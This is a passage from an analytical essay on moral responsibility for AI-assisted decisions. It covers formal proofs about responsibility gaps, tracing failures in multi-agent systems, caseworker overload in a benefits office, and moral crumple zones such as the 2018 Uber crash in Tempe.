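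Thoma's example is an automated rescue centre that can send a team to only one of two accidents. At the first, the team will certainly save one person. At the second, it has a 50% chance of saving three people and a 50% chance of saving nobody. The expected number of lives saved is 1 at the first accident and 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 at the second, so a risk-neutral system, which considers only expected value, will always send the team to the second. Thoma thinks that many human coordinators would choose to save the one person for certain, and that this would be neither irrational nor immoral. Preferring a safer option despite its lower expected value is called risk aversion.

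Now suppose a designer must choose one policy for a hundred separate emergencies of this kind. The safe policy saves exactly 100 people. The risky policy saves 150 on average, and there is only about a 0.04% chance that it does worse than the safe policy, which would require 33 or fewer of the hundred attempts to succeed.

| Number of emergencies | Saved by the safe policy | Saved on average by the risky policy | Chance that the risky policy saves fewer |
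|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 50% |
| 10 | 10 | 15 | 17% |
| 100 | 100 | 150 | 0.04% |

With a hundred emergencies, the safe policy looks unreasonably cautious. So a coordinator who faces one emergency can reasonably choose the certain rescue, while a designer who faces a hundred should choose the gamble every time, even though both understand the odds. Thoma notes that the standard approach in AI design, maximising the expected value of some measure of success, amounts to taking the designer's point of view.

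This challenges the common idea that users and designers share responsibility for an AI system's actions. Suppose the system gambles and the team saves nobody. The coordinator can tell the relatives that she would have saved the one person, and it seems unfair to blame her for a choice she would have rejected. If the designer instead made the system cautious out of respect for coordinators' judgement, it would seem unfair to blame the designer for the roughly fifty extra deaths per hundred emergencies. Thoma argues that people who will be held responsible have some claim to a decision framed from their own perspective, and that the system often cannot satisfy everyone's claim. Letting each user choose a level of caution would give users more control and therefore more responsibility, but designers would knowingly supply a product that almost certainly saves fewer people overall.

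Thoma's calculation assumes that the emergencies are independent. This assumption can fail for AI systems, because every copy may have the same flaw. In the extreme case, the gamble either succeeds in all hundred emergencies or fails in all of them, so the designer faces a 50% chance of saving 300 people and a 50% chance of saving nobody. Repeating the gamble then doesn't reduce the risk, and a cautious policy looks reasonable again.

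Blame is also harder to assign than answerability. The designer can explain the policy, the rescue service can explain why it bought the system, and the coordinator can explain why she relied on it. The caseworker in the benefits office makes 280 similar decisions a day, so her perspective may be closer to the designer's than to that of a coordinator with one emergency. The claimant has only one case, and she may accept that a policy produces fewer errors overall and still want to know why nobody read her consultant's letter.

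### When AI agents delegate to one another

Many newer systems consist of several AI agents that pass work to one another. The integrator might use one agent to summarise medical letters, another to apply the benefit rules, a third to check the result, and an "orchestrator" to assign the tasks. Ahmed, Anni and Rony (2026), in *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration*, point out that one agent's output often becomes another's input, so errors can spread and grow before anyone notices.

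Ordinary records may not be enough to trace such an error. In an example from *Auditable Agents* (2026), Agent A gives a task to Agent B, which uses another company's software to request data from an outside service. The service returns sensitive information. The log records Agent B's request, but not that Agent A started the task or how Agent B came to use that software, so an investigator can't reconstruct the chain of events that led to the request. *Auditable Agents* proposes measuring the fraction of actions for which investigators can recover the whole chain.

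*Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) argues that human organisations can limit the problem of many hands through a chain of command, which multi-agent systems lack. An orchestrator has nominal authority over the other agents but little access to their reasoning, and each of those agents controls its own task but lacks the wider context. The comparison is a little generous to human organisations, since Thompson thought relying on hierarchy distorts responsibility there too. Records can also be improved, and the paper calls for a model of how evidence should pass along the chain of agents.

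Researchers have tried to automate the search for the source of an error. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, collected failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems, and human annotators marked the agent and the step responsible for each failure. The best automated method identified the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step only 14.2% of the time, though these figures come from older language models. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that language models do the task well when researchers sample several answers and accept that a failure can have more than one reasonable explanation. Several explanations may be enough for an engineer who wants a list of things to fix, but a tribunal deciding who owes the claimant an answer would still have to choose between them.

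That choice can depend on a convention. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), a set of tests for tracing failures, counts a missed check as the decisive mistake when a later agent had the job of catching an earlier error. This makes sense for debugging, because the task was still recoverable until the later agent missed the error. In the benefits office, the same rule would attribute every undetected error to the caseworker, however little time she had to check, adding to the blame that falls on human operators.

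Sometimes there may be no faulty agent. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that agents can together produce behaviour that none of them shows alone, so some outcomes have no single point of failure. Suppose the agent that summarises letters reports "no further treatment", which is correct, and the agent that applies the rules classes claimants without treatment as recovered, which is right in most cases. Each works as its makers intended, but together they stop payments to a man whom no treatment can help. The integrator still chose to combine the agents and could have tested them together, so we can ask whether it took enough care.

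Finding such a person is harder when the agents belong to different organisations. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports that when agents trigger one another's behaviour, responsibility spreads over their owners, users and designers in ways that are difficult to untangle. If the benefits agency's agent misinterprets a reply from the tax office's agent, each office may have tested its own agent thoroughly, but perhaps neither had the job of testing them together. The claimant would need records from both offices to find out what went wrong, and even then she might not learn whose duty it was to prevent it.

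## Can it be proved that some gaps must remain?

A mathematical proof might show that every possible reorganisation would fail, which interviews can't do. Several researchers have tried to prove which ways of making decisions leave nobody responsible, often called a responsibility void in this literature. The proofs need a mathematical definition of responsibility, and their conclusions depend heavily on which definition the researchers choose.

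Suppose the benefits agency asks a lawyer, a doctor and an engineer to decide, by secret majority vote, whether it should buy an AI system. All three vote yes, and the system turns out to be dangerously unreliable. Each can truthfully say that her vote made no difference, because the agency would still have bought the system if she had voted no.

*Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025) uses a definition under which this excuse succeeds. An agent is counterfactually responsible for an outcome if, at some point, she had a strategy that would have prevented it whatever the others did. No member of the committee has such a strategy, because the other two can always outvote her. Nobody would be responsible after a 2–1 vote either, although each member of the majority could have reversed that result by switching sides. The definition rests on the principle that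 a person is responsible for what she has done only if she could have done otherwise. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave this principle its standard form in 1969, in a paper arguing that it is false.

Under Chockler and Halpern's measure, each voter's degree of causal responsibility for the 3–0 result is 1/2. So the result leaves a gap only if responsibility requires the power to prevent an outcome single-handedly.

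### Approving what most members reject

Now suppose the committee votes separately on two criteria, and the agency buys the system only if it passes both.

| Member | Is it accurate enough? | Can it explain its recommendations? | Should the agency buy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Doctor | Yes | No | No |
| Engineer | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The system passes each criterion by two votes to one, so the agency buys it, although two of the three members think it should not. The doctor and the engineer can say that they answered honestly and that their answers implied rejection. The lawyer wanted the system, so lacks this excuse. With three criteria, everyone has it, as in the panel that stopped a payment against the judgement of all its members. Philip Pettit concluded that nobody is responsible in such cases.

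Braham and van Hees (2018), in *Voids or Fragmentation*, disagree, because the members could have voted strategically. The doctor could have voted no on accuracy as well, and the system would have failed. Braham and van Hees call the supposed gap a "normative void", since it arises only if we think it wrong to vote against one's real opinion. That view may be reasonable here, because if the agency asked the doctor for an honest finding on accuracy, she would break her duty by giving a false one. The gap then depends on what we can fairly expect of committee members, which we can't work out from the votes.

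### Gaps, fragmentation or a dictator

Braham and van Hees hold a person responsible for an outcome if she meets three conditions. She must be able to act intentionally and tell right from wrong. Her act must have been a cause of the outcome, meaning that some set of actual acts was enough to produce the outcome with her act but not without it. And she must have had a reasonable alternative that was less likely to make her a cause. In the 3–0 vote, any two yes votes were enough and one alone was not, so all three members were causes. Each could have voted no, so all three are responsible.

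Gaps can still occur under this definition. In one of their examples, two friends agree to meet but forget to choose between a railway station and a café. Each has to guess, and they miss each other because they guess differently. Neither could have made a choice that was less likely to end this way, so neither is responsible for it.

Braham and van Hees also consider responsibility for particular features of an outcome. Their example is a hiring committee, but the same pattern of votes could occur in the benefits office. Suppose a panel of three can continue, halve or stop a payment. The option with the most votes wins, and the chair's vote decides a tie. The chair votes to halve the payment, another member votes to stop it and the third votes to continue it, so the agency halves it.

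The member who voted to stop the payment is responsible for the claimant losing money, because her vote helped bring that about and she could have voted to continue. She isn't responsible for the claimant keeping some money, since she did what she could to avoid it. The member who voted to continue is responsible for the claimant keeping some money, but not for the loss. The chair is responsible for both features. Braham and van Hees call this fragmentation, meaning that the people who bear some responsibility for an outcome are not all responsible for the same features of it.

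Braham and van Hees then prove that if a procedure with at least three possible outcomes never produces a gap or fragmentation, it has a dictator, someone who can bring about any of the outcomes whatever the others do. The proof assumes that there are no gaps, so each feature of the outcome has someone responsible for it. It also assumes that there is no fragmentation, so everyone who is responsible for anything is responsible for the same features, and therefore for all of them. These assumptions are hard to satisfy together, because a person who did her best to avoid a feature isn't responsible for it. Braham and van Hees take the smallest group that can force a given outcome and imagine its members and everyone else pushing for different results. If the group had two or more members, the assumptions would be violated in one of these cases, so one person must be able to force the outcome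 alone. Two people can't each be able to force a different outcome, so the same person can force them all.

The theorem requires at least three possible outcomes. If a panel can only stop or continue a payment, the outcome has just one feature in this sense, so responsibility for it cannot fragment. Ordinary majority voting then leaves no gap either, provided that each member thought somebody else might vote the same way. With three or more outcomes, the theorem shows only that some combination of votes, possibly a rare one, leads to a gap or fragmentation. Braham and van Hees also count any set of outcomes as a feature, including many that nobody would care about. They reply that the proof doesn't need all of these, but leave open which ones it does need.

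So the theorem does not show that gaps must remain, because they can be avoided by accepting fragmentation, which Braham and van Hees prefer. They see some drawbacks. To compare the chair's responsibility with that of the other two, a tribunal would have to decide how much each feature matters, and anyone trying to avoid blame could dispute its decision. People with equal votes may also end up with unequal responsibility. And people can be responsible for outcomes that conflict with their values. In the 2000 American presidential election, on this account, people in Florida who voted for Ralph Nader were responsible for George W. Bush's victory, even if they strongly opposed Bush, because they could have voted for Al Gore. In the case of the halved payment, though, fragmentation seems fair, because it would be strange to hold the member who voted to continue the payment responsible for the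 claimant's loss.

### When people decide in turn

Most work in the benefits office passes from one person to the next. Suppose a payment flagged by the system continues only if both the caseworker and a doctor agree. The caseworker decides first. She can stop the payment, which ends the case, or refer the file to the doctor, who then stops the payment or lets it continue. *Responsibility in Extensive Form Games* (Shi, 2023) analyses a procedure of the same form, in which the governor of Montana could grant a prisoner clemency only if a board recommended it.

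| Path through the procedure | Result | Who could have prevented it alone? | Who saw to it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworker stops the payment | Stopped | Nobody | Caseworker |
| Caseworker refers, doctor stops the payment | Stopped | Doctor | Doctor |
| Caseworker refers, doctor agrees to continue | Continued | Caseworker and doctor | Nobody |

If the caseworker stops the payment, nobody is counterfactually responsible. She could have referred the file, but the doctor might then have stopped the payment, so she could not have guaranteed that it would continue. The doctor never had a chance to act. This result is odd, because the caseworker plainly stopped the payment.

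Shi offers another definition that avoids it. An agent is responsible for "seeing to" an outcome if she could guarantee it from the start, kept that ability throughout, and removed the last chance of a different outcome. Whoever stops the payment meets this definition. But if the payment continues, nobody does, because neither the caseworker nor the doctor could guarantee that at the start. If the claimant turned out to be a fraudster, there would be a gap under this definition, while two people would be responsible under the other. Counting anyone who meets either definition as responsible leaves no gap on any path here, though Shi shows that some procedures have gaps even then.

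Naumov and Tao prove that, for yes-or-no decisions in which everyone knows what has happened so far, counterfactual responsibility leaves no gap if and only if the procedure is an "elected dictatorship", meaning that every path has a point at which one agent can guarantee either result. An elected dictatorship leaves no gap because that agent could have prevented the actual result. It is harder to prove that every procedure without a gap is an elected dictatorship. In the benefits office, the caseworker can guarantee that the payment stops but not that it continues, so the path where she stops it has no such point. The agency could close the gap by letting her continue payments on her own authority, but it would lose the doctor's compulsory check.

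Handing a decision to a committee doesn't necessarily create a gap. In an example from Naumov and Tao, a dean can decide a matter herself or pass it to three academics, who vote by secret ballot. None of the academics is ever responsible, but the dean always is, because she could have decided either way. Porter reached a similar conclusion about people who delegate to AI systems. A dean who had good reason to trust the committee may have done nothing wrong, so she can be responsible in this sense without being to blame.

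The theorem also depends on there being only two possible results. Suppose the caseworker can stop the payment or refer the file to the doctor, who can then continue the payment in full or halve it, but not stop it. Whatever the result, someone could have prevented it. The caseworker could have prevented a stop by referring the file, and the doctor could have prevented either of the other results by choosing the other one. Yet neither can guarantee whichever of the three results they choose, so the agency has closed the gap without giving anyone complete power.

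Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, prove that if people decide in turn, the procedure can ensure that no more than one person is responsible for each result only if it, too, is an elected dictatorship. With just two people, one of them must be a dictator from the start. Even in an elected dictatorship, however, more than one party can be responsible. The United States Congress can guarantee either result, because it can kill a bill or pass it over the president's veto. But if the president vetoes a bill and Congress fails to override the veto, both are responsible for its failure, since either could have made it law.

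Naumov and Tao call any case with two or more responsible agents "diffusion of responsibility", and warn that it can lead to a "circle of blame". This differs from accountability diffusion, in which no forum can effectively call anyone to account. If a caseworker and a doctor both sign a decision, a tribunal can question both. The secret ballot avoids diffusion in Naumov and Tao's sense only because nobody is responsible for its outcomes. An agency that treated avoiding diffusion as a goal in itself could therefore achieve it by making nobody answerable for its decisions.

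Changing the order of decisions can sometimes remove a responsibility gap. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, imagine a salsa team of one woman, Ann, and two men. The judges will disqualify the team unless Ann and at least one of the men wear the same colour. If all three choose independently and Ann matches neither man, nobody is responsible, because nobody could have guaranteed a match. If Ann chooses first, either man could have matched her, so both are responsible. If she chooses last, only she is responsible. But this doesn't always work. If the doctor went before the caseworker, there would be a gap whenever the doctor stopped a payment.

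These results assume that people know what others have done before them. In another of Naumov and Tao's examples, Alice holds a long and a short straw with the ends hidden, and Bob picks one. One choice would get him the long straw, but he can't know which, so it seems wrong to hold him responsible for drawing the short one. Naumov and Tao therefore count an agent as responsible only if the agent knew which strategy would have worked. A caseworker with an unclear file would be in Bob's position if she could stop or continue the payment on her own authority, because one decision would be right but she wouldn't know which. This requirement covers the knowledge condition only in a simple form, since it leaves out whether she ought to have found out more before deciding.

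### Responsibility for the gap itself

When the caseworker stops the payment, she isn't counterfactually responsible for the result, but she could have made sure that somebody would be. If she had referred the file and the doctor had stopped the payment, the doctor would have been responsible. *Higher-Order Responsibility* calls this second-order responsibility, which means being responsible for the fact that nobody is responsible. In its conference example, a reviewer who fails to review an assigned paper is responsible for the missing review. The chair has second-order responsibility if he or she never assigned the paper to anyone.

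There can also be gaps at the second and higher orders. Suppose the agency adds a manager after the doctor, and the payment continues only if all three agree. If the manager stops it, she is responsible in the ordinary sense, because the other two had already agreed and she could have let it continue. If the doctor stops it, he has second-order responsibility, because he could have left the decision to the manager. If the caseworker stops it, nobody has first- or second-order responsibility, because she couldn't be sure that the doctor would pass the file on. But she could have avoided that gap by referring the file, so she has third-order responsibility.

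*Higher-Order Responsibility* proves that if each of *n* agents acts once, in a fixed order and knowing the earlier choices, then for every bad outcome that the agents together could have avoided, at least one agent has responsibility of the *n*th order or lower. Shi had already proved that responsibility gaps also eventually disappear when agents can act more than once, though it may take many more orders.

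This appears to remove responsibility gaps altogether, but it does so by widening what counts as responsibility. The wider definition captures something important in the conference example, because a chair has a duty to find reviewers. It fits the benefits office less well. The caseworker, the doctor and the manager would each have stopped the payment, yet the earlier a person acts, the more remote her responsibility becomes. A claimant would complain that the caseworker had stopped her money, rather than that the caseworker had failed to ensure that someone would be responsible.

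### Checking a procedure for gaps

To confirm that a procedure has no gaps before using it, an agency has to establish that *for every* combination of choices with a bad outcome, *there is* someone with an alternative that would have avoided it *for every* choice that people after her could make. Computer scientists classify such problems by their number of alternating "for every" and "there is" layers. This one has three, which puts it in a class called Π₃, and Jiang and Naumov prove that it is as hard as any problem in that class. Checking that no more than one person is ever responsible has only two layers (Π₂). Surprisingly, checking for both properties at once is also in Π₂. According to *Higher-Order Responsibility*, each further order of responsibility adds two layers.

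No method can quickly check every procedure of this kind unless P = NP, which would mean that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Checking is hard because a short set of rules can describe a huge number of cases. Thirty yes-or-no decisions, for example, can combine in more than a billion ways. If someone writes out the whole tree of possibilities, the time a computer needs to check it grows only moderately with the tree's size, and three paths are easy to check by hand. These results matter more to a company that connects dozens of AI agents, but they show only that no fast method works for all systems. The company's own system could still be free of gaps or easy to check.

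### The Accountability Horizon

These theorems are not specific to AI and would apply equally to an office of clerks with paper files. In *The Accountability Horizon*, Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026) instead try to prove that holding individuals accountable becomes impossible once AI agents are autonomous enough.

They represent people and AI agents as a network in which arrows show who influences whom. Their theorem applies only if the network has a loop that includes at least one person and one AI agent. The benefits system would be part of such a loop if it learned from the caseworkers' approvals, because its recommendations already influence what they approve.

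The theorem uses two measures of an AI agent's autonomy, each running from 0 to 1. Executive autonomy is the probability that the agent does something its supervisor would not approve. Epistemic autonomy is how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. Tibebu and Shemtaga multiply the two, so an agent with scores of 0.9 and 0.8 has a combined autonomy of 0.72. The theorem depends on *A*, the lowest combined score among the AI agents in such loops.

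Tibebu and Shemtaga then lay down four axioms for dividing responsibility for an outcome into shares:

- **Attributability:** an agent can have a share only if it had a causal effect on the outcome.
- **Foreseeability bound:** an agent's share cannot exceed the probability of the outcome, given what the agent did and knew.
- **Non-vacuity:** at least one agent's share reaches some minimum.
- **Completeness:** the shares add up to 1.

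The proof considers an outcome that only the members of a loop can affect, so that only they can have shares. A lemma shows that no member can foresee the outcome with a probability above 1 − *A*, because each member's prediction depends on an AI agent that is partly unpredictable. The AI agents face the same limit, because they can't fully predict how the others will respond to them. Each share is therefore at most 1 − *A*, and the shares in a loop of *k* members add up to at most *k*(1 − *A*). Completeness requires them to add up to 1, which is impossible if *A* is greater than 1 − 1/*k*, a threshold called the Accountability Horizon. It is 0.5 for a loop of two, about 0.67 for three and 0.9 for ten. With three members and an *A* of 0.7, no share can exceed 0.3, so at least a tenth of the responsibility belongs to nobody.

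In Tibebu and Shemtaga's invented examples, a hospital system scores 0.175, far below its threshold of 0.67, and a group of trading agents scores 0.621, just below the same threshold. Raising the trading group's autonomy to 0.7 takes it over the threshold. They also generated 3,000 random networks and found unassigned responsibility only in those above the threshold. This result was almost guaranteed, because the formulas for the threshold and the unassigned share are rearrangements of each other. Tibebu and Shemtaga say that the simulation tests only the model's internal consistency.

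The lemma is wrong as stated. Suppose *A* is 0.7 and the loop can end only with the payment stopping or continuing. The lemma would limit the probability of each outcome to 0.3, but the two probabilities must add up to 1. The mistake is to infer that people with little information about an outcome must give it a low probability. Someone who knows nothing about how a lottery draws its numbers can still be almost certain that a particular ticket will lose. With two possible outcomes, the lemma fails whenever *A* is above 0.5, and the threshold is never lower than that.

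A simpler claim is still true: if the foreseeability limits of everyone involved add up to less than 1, their shares of responsibility can't add up to 1. But this can happen without any AI. Suppose a man loads one bullet into a six-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder, aims at a stranger and pulls the trigger, and the stranger dies. Under the foreseeability bound, the man's share of the responsibility is at most 1/6, and there is nobody else to take the rest. This example also contradicts Tibebu and Shemtaga's claim that full accountability is always possible below the threshold or without a loop. Their argument assumes that the limits add up to at least 1.

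The proof also leaves out many of the people whom critics of responsibility gaps would blame. It requires an outcome that nobody outside the loop affects, but the manager's quota affects how carefully the caseworkers read, and the developer's choice of training data affects what the system recommends. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that such outcomes always exist because an outsider's act doesn't change the rules by which members of the loop respond to one another. But the act can still change what the members respond to, and so can affect the outcome.

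### Which axiom to give up

If someone repaired the proof, it would show that nobody can accept all the axioms for a sufficiently autonomous system. A critic could choose which axiom to reject, but rejecting non-vacuity wouldn't remove the contradiction, which doesn't depend on it.

Kiener would presumably reject completeness. He holds that the designer and the owner of a self-driving car are each answerable for the whole crash, so there is no fixed total to divide between them. If responsibility doesn't come in shares of a whole, a sum below 1 doesn't mean that anything is missing. Matthias could reject completeness for the opposite reason, since he thinks some of what machines do is nobody's responsibility. Tibebu and Shemtaga point out that a weaker version of the axiom only moves the threshold. If half the responsibility may go unassigned, the threshold for a loop of three rises from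 about 0.67 to 0.83. But the weaker version still assumes that responsibility has a fixed total.

Those who trace harm to the decision to deploy a system would reject the foreseeability bound. A developer who knows that one recommendation in twenty will be wrong has foreseen such errors and, in their view, can be fully responsible for releasing the system carelessly. Limiting the developer's share of responsibility to 5% confuses the probability of harm with the seriousness of the fault. The example of the man with the revolver is a good reason to accept their view.

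A critic could also let groups bear responsibility. Tibebu and Shemtaga accept that the impossibility disappears if the causal requirement applies only to the group as a whole, a view they associate with Ubuntu and Confucian ethics. They suggest assigning responsibility to coalitions of agents, but haven't yet worked out how. Alternatively, the agency could keep every axiom and change the system, for instance by stopping it from learning from the caseworkers' approvals.

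A theorem of this kind can prove that a gap exists only relative to a definition of responsibility. An agency that wants one person with the power to prevent each wrongful stop can still use Naumov and Tao's result to learn that its two-signature rule won't provide one. But Matthias and his critics disagree about which definition to use. In the careful version of the benefits case, where everyone did their job, a proof that nobody met a certain definition would not settle whether the claimant was entitled to find someone who met it.

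## What is moral overload, and who carries it?

Claimants and courts can blame someone without agreeing on a definition of responsibility. If the benefits agency requires a caseworker to sign every decision, she may take the blame when a payment wrongly stops, even if she had no realistic chance of catching the error. This is the kind of moral overload that arises in AI oversight. In an older use of the term, a person can be overloaded even if nobody blames her.

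### More duties than anyone can meet

The older use of "moral overload" comes from the economist Timur Kuran, whose definition Van den Hoven, Lokhorst and Van de Poel (2012) set out in *Engineering and the Problem of Moral Overload*. An agent has to choose one option from her opportunity set, which contains everything physically and practically possible for her. Each of her values sets a minimum that an option must meet. The options that meet every minimum form her moral opportunity set. If that set is empty, she is morally overloaded, because whatever she does will violate at least one of her values.

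Suppose the caseworker believes she owes each claimant a twenty-minute review. She also believes she ought to get through 280 files a day, because new applicants wait longer for their first payment when she falls behind. She has time for only 21 such reviews a day, so she cannot do both.

Even a single duty can cause overload when a person lacks the means to fulfil it. In an example from *What Do We Have to Lose?*, a man called Jaap believes he is obliged to attend a protest in the United States but can't afford the flight. The caseworker's lack of time creates a similar problem.

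When duties conflict, even the best available choice leaves one unmet, and the guilt or regret that follows is called moral residue. According to Kuran, people cope with such conflicts by making up for the failure later, persuading themselves that there was no conflict, avoiding situations where it arises, or revising their values. Van den Hoven and colleagues are wary of revising values, and quote the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's objection that people who weaken a moral code to avoid dilemmas put their own state of mind ahead of the people the code protects. If the caseworker decided that ninety seconds was long enough, she would feel better without making the claimant any safer.

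A better response, they argue, is to change the situation. They start from a principle of the philosopher Ruth Barcan Marcus, that we ought to act in such a way that if we ought to do one thing and ought to do another, we can do both. With O for "it is obligatory that" and M for "it is possible that", they write this as:

O(OA & OB → M(A & B))

They treat it as equivalent to the simpler O(OA → MA), which means that we ought to make it possible to do whatever we ought to do. The two are equivalent if anyone who ought to do A and ought to do B also ought to do both. Neither formula means that we can always do what we ought to do. If "possible" means possible in practice, we often can't, and the principle requires us to correct that.

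Technology can help because a new technology can make possible what was impossible with an older one. In an example from van den Hoven and colleagues, you feel obliged to go to your new neighbours' party but also have to look after your baby, and no babysitter is free. A baby monitor lets you fulfil both duties, whereas in ancient Greece you would have had to neglect one. They conclude that innovation can be moral progress when it enlarges the opportunity set, and that engineers have a responsibility to design with this in mind.

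They admit that innovation can also create dilemmas. Prenatal tests, for example, force some parents to make a painful choice they would not otherwise have faced. A technical solution may also miss a social problem. Farmers could grow more food without ending world hunger if the main problem is how we distribute food, income and land.

The benefits system could in principle be a helpful innovation. If it could safely settle all but 21 of the day's files, the caseworker could spend twenty minutes on each remaining file and still finish on time. But the manager could then raise the quota and overload her again. The manager could also relieve her without any new technology by hiring more staff. People often face impossible choices because somebody made a bad choice earlier. *Ethics in the COVID-19 pandemic* makes a similar point about governments that cut health budgets and so made dilemmas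 more likely when the pandemic came.

### Ninety seconds a file

In AI oversight, the overload comes from what others expect the caseworker to have checked. Her quota leaves her ninety seconds for each file, but a proper review takes twenty minutes. Reviewing all 280 files properly would take more than 93 hours, which is a full day's work for more than thirteen caseworkers.

We can also estimate how many errors she would miss. Suppose all 280 files carry a recommendation to stop a payment and one recommendation in twenty is wrong, which makes fourteen errors a day. Suppose too that a proper review always finds an error, and that she reviews as many randomly chosen files as she can and approves the rest unread.

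| Time a proper review takes | Files she can review properly | Errors she catches, on average | Errors she signs, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 seconds | 280 | 14 | 0 |
| 5 minutes | 84 | 4.2 | 9.8 |
| 20 minutes | 21 | 1.05 | 12.95 |

The twenty minutes for a proper review is an assumption, but she would still sign most of the errors if it took only five. If the system showed her how uncertain each recommendation was, she could do better by spending her time on the most doubtful files.

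A tribunal could easily overlook all this, because it would normally examine one file, perhaps with a consultant's letter on top, and correctly find that the caseworker could have read the letter. She could have reviewed any one of the 280 files properly, but not all of them. To judge how much control she had, the tribunal would need to know about the other 279.

Overloaded people sometimes blame themselves. *Conceptualizing moral health for military moral injury care* uses "moral overload" for people who take on more than their fair share of responsibility for a harm, and whose guilt and shame then damage their ability to function morally. A conscientious caseworker who learned that she had signed thirteen wrongful stops in a day might react this way even if nobody accused her.

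Devitt (2022) has a similar worry about armies that use AI to help choose targets. Armies often explain civilian deaths by pointing to a few "bad apples", who kill deliberately, or "mad apples", who have lost the ability to make sound decisions. Devitt adds "cooked apples", good soldiers whom the army has put in a position where they can't decide well. In Devitt's view, people are blameworthy only if they understood the situation, could intervene and were free to decide for themselves. An operator who has to accept or reject a computer's assessment in the middle of a battle may fail all three conditions. Devitt expects society to punish such operators anyway, because it wants somebody to be accountable.

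### Moral crumple zones

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) gave this pattern its best-known name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone is the nearest human operator, who absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, even though she had limited control over it. This protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators relied on readings from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that too much water was flowing and shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident much worse. Newspapers reported that human error was the main cause. Yet the plant's managers had known about a clogged pipe for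 weeks and had chosen not to shut down the reactor to fix it, and other people had designed the control room.

Elish finds a similar pattern in aviation. American regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, even though software does most of the flying. Under the certification rules, an autopilot has worked correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. But pilots pay less attention and lose some of their skill when they rarely fly by hand, so they may be least able to take over when they need to. If the pilot then fails, the autopilot still counts as having worked correctly, and the failure appears to be entirely the pilot's.

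Not every accident with a complex machine produces a moral crumple zone. In the 1980s, a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses because of a software error. The technicians could tell something was wrong only when patients reported pain. By the time the press reported the accidents, months of investigation had pointed to the manufacturer. Elish thinks operators are more exposed to blame when an accident gets immediate publicity, when they could see some sign of trouble, and when the machine performed as designed.

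Two of these conditions fit the benefits office. The caseworker had the whole file in front of her, and a system with a stated error rate of one in twenty performs as designed when it gets 14 of 280 files wrong. The agency could therefore say that the system met its specification and that the caseworker failed to check.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel. Her job was to watch the road and take over if the system failed.

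According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian or correctly predicted her path. By the time it calculated that a collision was imminent, it was too late to avoid one. Uber had designed the system not to brake hard if that would only reduce the force of a crash, and relied on the safety driver to do so instead. It had also switched off Volvo's built-in collision warning and automatic emergency braking. Vasquez looked up about a second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

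The NTSB gave the probable cause as the driver's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It listed as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of drivers, and lack of adequate measures against "automation complacency", people's tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. It also listed the pedestrian's decision to cross away from a crosswalk and the state's lax oversight of testing. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber had cut the number of safety drivers in each car from two to one less than five months before the crash, and that the unit running the tests had no standalone safety division.

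Prosecutors declined to charge Uber as a corporation. Only the driver, Vasquez, faced criminal charges, for negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty in July 2023 to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation (Newsday, 2023). Her lawyer argued that Uber shared the blame because an accident was only a matter of time once the company had put her in the car without a colleague. The prosecutor replied that she had "one job and one job only", which was to watch the road.

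If the prosecutor was right, Vasquez was not overloaded in Kuran's sense, because she had a single duty. It is also harder to argue that she lacked control than that the caseworker did. The NTSB found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. The car had been driving itself for only about nineteen minutes, so the length of the trip hardly excuses her. If she chose to watch a television programme, as the authorities said, we can trace her failure to that choice. Her lawyers said that she was reading messages in Uber's own app on a work phone while the programme played on another phone on the passenger seat. If they were right, and Uber expected drivers to read messages on the road, some of the blame would shift to Uber. The case ended in a plea, so no trial decided between the two accounts.

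Elish wrote before the NTSB's final report and the plea, and the finding about an attentive driver weakens the suggestion that blaming Vasquez was simply a mistake. The way the blame was distributed is better evidence of a moral crumple zone. The NTSB called her prolonged distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". A company that puts one person in a car that mostly drives itself should expect that person's attention to wander and plan for it. Vasquez may well have deserved some blame, but others may have too.

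### Does the overseer feel responsible?

Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, tested whether people feel responsible for what a machine does when they have little control over it. Each of the 274 participants, recruited online, watched ten forty-second videos of flights by an autonomous delivery drone. In each flight the drone got into difficulty, for example because of bad weather, and a sound signalled that the participant should take over. Ten seconds later the video stopped, and the participant had seven seconds to pick one of six possible actions or reject them all.

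The researchers divided participants into four groups. One group could choose from all six actions. For the others, a simulated AI system greyed out the actions it classed as unsafe, leaving four, two or only one. In the first nine flights, the correct action was always among those available. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so every participant experienced at least one crash. Participants then rated how responsible they, the AI and its developer were, on a seven-point scale.

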